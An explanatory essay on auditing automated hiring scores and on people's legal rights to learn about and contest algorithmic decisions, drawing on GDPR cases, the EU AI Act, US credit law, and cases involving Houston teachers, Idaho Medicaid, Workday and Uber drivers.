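An audit triggered by change responds sooner and is not repeated while the screen stays the same. However, someone has to notice the change and admit that it matters, and the vendor has a motive to call every update minor. The vendor could also make changes in small steps. If an audit is triggered only when an update changes the impact ratio by 0.02, six updates that each lower it by 0.01 would take it from 0.84 to 0.78 without triggering one. To prevent this, the auditor should compare every update with the version she audited, as Ceross and Zhu do, and not with the previous update.

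The call centre would do better with a yearly audit of real applicants and rescoring after each change in between. An audit would then expire after twelve months or when a change takes the result beyond the agreed margin, whichever comes first. The employer would have to mark the published result as out of date on the day the audit expired.

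## What a person affected by a decision can find out and challenge

Even an up-to-date audit describes applicants only as a group. The woman who scored 0.58 wants to know why the employer rejected her and whether she can do anything about it, but the e-mail she received may not mention a model. Whether she can get an explanation or challenge the decision depends heavily on where she lives.

### Learning that a model was used

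In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data, whether a private company or a public body holds it. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller, whoever decides why and how to use the data, to disclose that it makes automated decisions. The call centre would probably do this in a privacy notice attached to its application form, but few applicants read the notice. An applicant who missed it can write to the call centre under Article 15 to ask whether it makes automated decisions.

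These duties apply to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example, and the call centre fits because nobody reads an application that scores below 0.6. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a case about a German credit bureau, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to deal with someone. The ruling makes it harder for an employer to claim that a human decided because recruiters glanced at each score before pressing "reject". It also means that the vendor may have made a decision about the applicant too. Whether she can demand answers from the vendor directly depends on whether it is a controller or handles her data on the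 employer's instructions.

The United States has no general equivalent. New York City requires employers to post a notice telling candidates that software will score them, but investigators found that few employers had done so. In most of the country, a job applicant may never learn that software scored her.

### Asking for the data and the reasons

Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her data and, for automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved". The first copy is free, and the employer normally has a month to reply. A useful letter would ask for:

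- her data in the form in which the scoring model received them;
- her score, the threshold, the model version and the date;
- the factors that counted most for and against her, in plain language;
- what difference in her data would have produced a pass;
- whether anyone looked at her application before the rejection, and what that person saw;
- the source of any data that she did not supply, and the names of the companies that received her data.

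The first item could settle the matter. If the CV reader dropped her foreign degree, she can see the omission by comparing the model's inputs with the CV she sent, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. She can then have the record corrected under Article 16.

Companies are more reluctant to give reasons than data. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the scoring company to explain the logic of the assessment. The scoring company had said only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from saying more.

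A federal court ruled against the company in October 2019. The ruling became final, but the company disclosed nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that CK had already received enough information. CK sued again. By then there were signs that the information she had was inaccurate as well as incomplete. It indicated that her credit was very good, but she had been refused based on a profile that rated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

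The Viennese court that heard CK's second case appointed an expert, who said she would need at least the data about her that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores produced by the company with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

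The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, clear enough for her to understand which of her data the company had used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex. If the real profile differed from the result reported to CK, Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain the difference.

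The call centre therefore could not meet its duty by sending the applicant a table of 20 weights. But a plain explanation is usually harder to check than a formula. A friend who knows some statistics could recalculate the 0.58 from the weights and her own inputs. If she learns only that her career gap counted against her, nobody outside the company can confirm it. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, and it said little in its answer about how CK could verify what the company told her.

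Its answer on trade secrets partly makes up for this. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. EU law therefore rules out the Austrian provision that generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. An official who has the formula can check whether the company's plain-language account is true, if the authority employs someone able to do so.

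### "With two more years' experience you would have passed"

The CJEU suggested that a simple way to explain a profile is to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation.

Suppose again that the scoring model is a logistic regression, in which a weighted total, z, determines the score. A score of 0.58 corresponds to a z of 0.323, and the threshold of 0.6 corresponds to 0.405, so the applicant fell short by 0.082. If each year of experience adds 0.05 to z, one more year would not have been enough, but two would have raised her score to 0.604, so it is true to tell her that she would have passed with two more years' experience.

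A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to an applicant's data that would have changed the decision, given one version of the model, one threshold and no change to her other data. Anyone allowed to submit a test application can try to refute it. The applicant can also use it to get a rough idea of how close she came to a different decision.

Telling a rejected applicant that more experience would have raised her score to 0.604 does not establish that experience was the reason for her rejection. If the model subtracts 0.1 from z for each year of a career gap, a gap one year shorter would also have raised her score to 0.604. Both explanations are true, and the employer chooses which to send. The one about experience sounds like ordinary hiring practice, while the one about the gap might prompt her to consult a lawyer, since she spent that time nursing a parent and women may have more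 such gaps than men. A regulator could require companies to list every change to a single factor that would have reversed the result, or at least forbid them to leave out the smallest.

The explanation also does not guarantee that two more years of experience will be enough when she reapplies. If the recruiters have raised the threshold to 0.7 by then, she would have needed eleven more years. The vendor may also have retrained the model. An equally accurate model might have passed her with no change to her application, but a counterfactual explanation cannot show this because it covers only the model in use. It also cannot show whether the model should count experience at all, or how the model treats other people.

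### Contesting the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision of this kind, unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on their explicit consent. The call centre would probably argue that the decision is necessary for a contract, since two recruiters can't read 5,000 applications. The applicant could reply that a third recruiter could read many of them.

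Where the employer relies on necessity or consent, the applicant can give her point of view, contest the result and demand that a person intervene. She could explain that she was nursing a parent, which the form had no field for. These rights don't entitle her to an interview. A reviewer who sees her full CV and letter might change the decision, but one who sees only "0.58, below threshold" has no reason to, so her letter should ask what any reviewer saw.

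Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers some decisions that fall outside the GDPR's rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It can apply when an employer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a recruiter reads the score and then makes the final decision. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the employer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

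The starting date of this right is arguable. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the rules on high-risk systems in employment. But the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that duties the amendments do not address keep their original dates. On this reading, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. An employer could reply that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are also postponed, so no system yet counts as high-risk. The applicant's argument seems stronger, but it would be safer for her to cite the GDPR in the same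 letter. The AI Act's separate duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them is postponed until December 2027.

### American credit notices

Since the 1970s, Americans who are denied credit have had a right to know why. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must notify the applicant, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and either state the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them. It cannot give failure to reach the required score as a reason. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it relied on, with the main factors behind that score. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

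The lender must send the notice whether a model or a bank manager made the decision, and it reaches people who would never have thought to ask. But the applicant can't learn from a reason such as "length of employment" how much longer she needed to be employed, and the lender doesn't have to reconsider unless an error comes to light.

An applicant to the call centre can find out much less. Before an employer rejects her because of a background report, it must give her a copy, but that rule may well not cover a score that a vendor calculates purely from her own application. If she suspects discrimination, she will probably have to sue to find out more.

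### Houston's teachers and Idaho's care budgets

Houston teachers sued their school district through their union over scores that used their pupils' test results. Neither the teachers nor the district could check the scores, because SAS, the company that owned the software, treated its method as a trade secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge considered whether the district could dismiss teachers based on these scores. The judge rejected several of the teachers' claims but let one go to trial, under the constitutional rule that government may not take away a person's property, which can include a secure job, without due process.

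He was particularly troubled by how hard it was to correct a mistake. The software compared teachers with one another, so an error in one teacher's data could affect everybody's scores. The district had told teachers that it could not correct one score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change all the others.

The case ended in a settlement. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of these scores while they remained unverifiable, and it paid the union's legal costs. The judge had written that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave SAS's trade secrets intact, and SAS did keep them. Under the CJEU's solution, by contrast, an official looks at the secret on the person's behalf. The Houston approach needs no technical expertise from the court and gives the buyer a reason to demand software that people can check. Its drawback is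 that no teacher found out whether her own score had been wrong.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho got to see the formula that the state's Medicaid programme used to set each person's yearly budget for care. Around 2011 many budgets fell sharply, and the state would not explain why, at first calling the formula a trade secret. With help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), several of the adults sued on behalf of roughly 4,000 people.

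The court ordered the state to disclose the formula, which was in a spreadsheet. The plaintiffs' experts could then examine how the state had derived it from past records, and they learned that the state had discarded about two-thirds of those records because of gaps and errors. In 2016 the judge ruled that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process and that the notices people received did not explain the cuts well enough. Courts had already stopped many of the cuts while the case went on. Under a later settlement, the state agreed to develop a new method.

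The important discovery in Idaho was that the formula's weights came from a damaged set of records. If the state had given each person only the formula and her own inputs, she could have confirmed the arithmetic but would not have learned about the problem in the data behind the formula.

Both groups relied on due process, which binds public bodies. The call centre is a private company, so its applicant would need a different law, most likely one against discrimination. A statistical pattern of discrimination is very hard to see from a single file.

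### Why one record cannot reveal a disparity

Suppose the rejected applicant is 52 and suspects that the screen disadvantages people over 40. Two possible screens, A and B, each pass 40% of younger applicants. Screen A also passes 40% of older applicants, while Screen B passes 20%, which gives it an impact ratio of 0.5.

A rejected older applicant's file contains the same line under either screen: score 0.58, threshold 0.6, rejected. Screen A rejects 60% of older applicants and screen B, the biased one, rejects 80%, so her rejection is only a third more likely under screen B and is very weak evidence of bias. More detail about her own case would not help much. An explanation that mentioned the year she left school would be a good clue to how a disparity might arise, but it would not show whether one exists or how large it is.

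Files from other older applicants would not be enough either. If 50 of them shared their results and 10 had passed, they would still need the younger applicants' pass rate to compare with their own 20%. If 50 younger applicants also shared their results and 20 had passed, the standard test for a difference between two rates would give a z of 2.2, which is significant at the 5% level. With the same rates but only 20 people in each group, z would be 1.4, which is not significant. A hundred applicants can therefore build a case by pooling records that are useless individually, provided the people who share their results resemble those who do not.

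### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting software, and that every one rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday says its customers make the decisions. In an early ruling, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue because, by Mobley's account, employers had handed part of their traditional role, including rejecting applicants, to Workday's tools. On that theory, a vendor can be required to answer claims from applicants it never dealt with.

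The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed Mobley to notify other people over 40 who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and invite them to join his age discrimination claim. Judge Lin reasoned that whether the system disadvantages older applicants is a question with the same answer for all of them, even though their qualifications and the employers differed. When Workday suggested that the group might number in the hundreds of millions, Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

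These people were hard to find because applicants often don't know whose software an employer uses. The plaintiffs proposed showing applicants a full list of Workday's customers so they could pick out the employers they had applied to. According to HR Dive, Workday objected that this would unfairly harm its customers and its own competitive position. Lin accepted that disclosure could be harmful and had Workday give a list to an administrator instead. More than 15,000 people have joined.

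In the lawsuit, Workday had to explain how one tool, Candidate Skills Match, works. The tool extracts skills from the job advert and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can switch it off. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a ruling of 29 May 2026 that also required Workday to give the plaintiffs reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire.

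The same ruling denied the plaintiffs Workday's own bias tests and the applicant data, the two things that would have helped them most. Attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data for them and their purpose was legal advice. Workday had publicly stated that it tests for bias, but the court held that this did not waive the privilege. The court could not treat Workday as controlling the applicant data because, as CDF Labor Law (2026) explains, Workday's contract makes each customer the owner of its data. When the plaintiffs demanded data from some of those customers, the customers told them to ask Workday.

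The ruling on bias tests could weaken accountability well beyond this case. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend that companies have lawyers direct such tests so that the tests stay privileged. A vendor that follows this advice can find a disparity, keep it secret and still advertise that it tests for bias. Legislators could prevent this by requiring tests whose results go to a regulator or the public, since companies would find it hard to claim that those tests were confidential legal advice.

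The plaintiffs did better in the following weeks. Lin ruled on 22 June that their claims under California law could proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. In the latest ruling, which Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on 6 July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier decision that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law. According to HR Dive (2026), an amended complaint from March also alleges that the tools took account of medical leave and gaps in employment, an allegation similar to the call-centre applicant's complaint.

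On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence its AI scored them. It says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they had obtained do not include it. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

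Workday's point about the identical outcomes is fair, for the same reason that one rejection cannot distinguish screen A from screen B. But the applicants lack evidence that software scored them largely because nobody told them at the time. A notice with each rejection would have made it fairly easy to decide who belongs in the group. If Workday is right about the missing ages, then after more than three years there is still no statistical answer to the central question of the case, whether older applicants do worse. The 15,000 people who joined can give their ages, but a comparison also needs results from younger applicants, who had no reason to join.

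### The Uber drivers who pooled their data

Uber drivers in the United Kingdom obtained such numbers without a lawsuit of their own. Uber originally charged passengers there by time and distance and took a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, in which a formula sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid, and Uber forbade them to ask. They could still request their own data under the UK GDPR, and the non-profit Worker Info Exchange made such requests on drivers' behalf.

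Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed data from 258 Uber drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They believe it is the first large-scale algorithm audit based on people's requests for their own data, apart from a German project on credit scores. The drivers also helped decide what to measure. At a session with 15 of them, participants argued that time spent waiting for a job should count as work. An employment tribunal had taken the same view and the Supreme Court had upheld it, but Uber pays only for the drive to the passenger and the trip itself.

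A typical reply from Uber held 40 to 45 files, with no ID linking trips to payments, so the researchers matched them by time. They could not work out Uber's share for the year from February 2022 because the meaning of the passenger fare field had changed.

Uber drivers' average pay, adjusted for inflation and counting waiting time, fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. By Uber's definition of working time, it fell from £37.01 to £35.91. These figures don't deduct the cost of fuel, insurance or repairs. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

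Uber had said that its share of fares remained stable at 25%, which matched the average across trips. But the median was 29%, and on some trips Uber took more than half. It also took a larger percentage of expensive fares, so the average across trips understates its share of the total money. If Uber takes 15% of a £10 fare and 35% of a £40 fare, the average is 25%, but Uber keeps £15.50 out of £50, or 31%. Binns and colleagues calculate that the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver was on a trip, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70.

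A driver who looked only at his own records could easily have misjudged how the new system affected drivers' pay. Of the 114 drivers with data for the whole of both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change, but 21 earned more and might reasonably have thought the system was an improvement.

Binns and colleagues also tested whether drivers' experience had lost its value. They trained a simple statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in the next. They scored its predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than always guessing the average. The model scored 0.84 when trained on 2021 and tested on 2022, −54 when trained on 2022 and tested on 2023, and 0.89 when trained on 2023 and tested on 2024. Pay had therefore changed to a new pattern rather than become random. Drivers would have to learn that pattern from scratch, and Uber could change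 it again.

The 258 drivers are a small fraction of the country's 100,000 or so. They volunteered, and people with a grievance are probably more likely to volunteer. They were also somewhat younger than drivers in general. The number of drivers and the demand for rides changed over the same period, so Binns and colleagues do not claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay or the longer waits. Their findings about Uber's share are firmer, because the variation from trip to trip follows directly from the new system.

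The drivers obtained inputs and results from Uber's internal systems without the company having to disclose its pricing formula. Academics and journalists who test a system from outside usually get less. Worker Info Exchange has used the findings in its campaigns, but they had not restored anyone's pay when the study appeared. A similar American project, *FairFare* (2025), has had a clearer effect on the law. It pooled data on 76,625 rides from 45 drivers and supplied the figures to organisers campaigning for a bill. On average, passengers paid $24.71 and drivers received $13.60 plus tips. Binns and colleagues credit the project with influencing a Colorado law that makes companies show drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a ride.

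Applicants to the call centre could do the same with their files and add their ages, which the employer may never have recorded. They would be harder to organise than drivers, because they don't know one another and most apply only once.

### Who can use these rights

A common objection to such rights is that they leave enforcement to the people least able to do it. Someone who has just lost a job, or whose care budget has been cut, has to know the law, write to the company, understand the reply and persist when the company refuses.

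The record mostly supports the objection. In a dispute over €10 a month, CK won a final judgment in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it more than five years later. Binns and colleagues report that getting Uber to answer often took complaints to regulators and legal representation, and that the audit would have been impossible without years of work by Worker Info Exchange. Having lawyers doesn't guarantee progress either. Law360 reports that in January 2026 Lin said evidence indicated the lawyers in the Workday case had been "asleep at the wheel".

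Yet the successful cases affected far more people than those who brought them. CK's case settled what every company in the EU must explain. The Houston settlement protected teachers who had never complained, and a case brought by a handful of people in Idaho changed the situation of about 4,000 people. In most of these cases, an organisation such as a union, the ACLU or Worker Info Exchange did the persistent work. The rights seem to work best when such organisations use them to get evidence that a company would otherwise withhold. Someone acting alone can use them to correct a wrong record, but can't achieve much more with them.

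Legislators could keep these rights while taking much of the burden of using them off individuals. They could require employers to send a notice and reasons with every automated rejection, as American lenders already do, so that applicants don't need to know to ask. They could let a union collect its members' files with a single request in a standard format. Binns and colleagues consider mass data requests a promising research tool. They also want regulation or collective agreements to make platforms more transparent, because companies resist such requests and the personal data need careful handling.

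Giving reasons and reviewing contested rejections would add a modest amount of work for the call centre. Its screen rejects about 3,500 people a year. The software can generate the reasons, so most of the work would be human review. If one in ten people contested the decision and each review took 15 minutes, the two recruiters would spend a total of about 88 hours a year on reviews. Confident and well-informed people would still be more likely to contest. The employer could correct for that by having the recruiters also read a random sample of the uncontested rejections.
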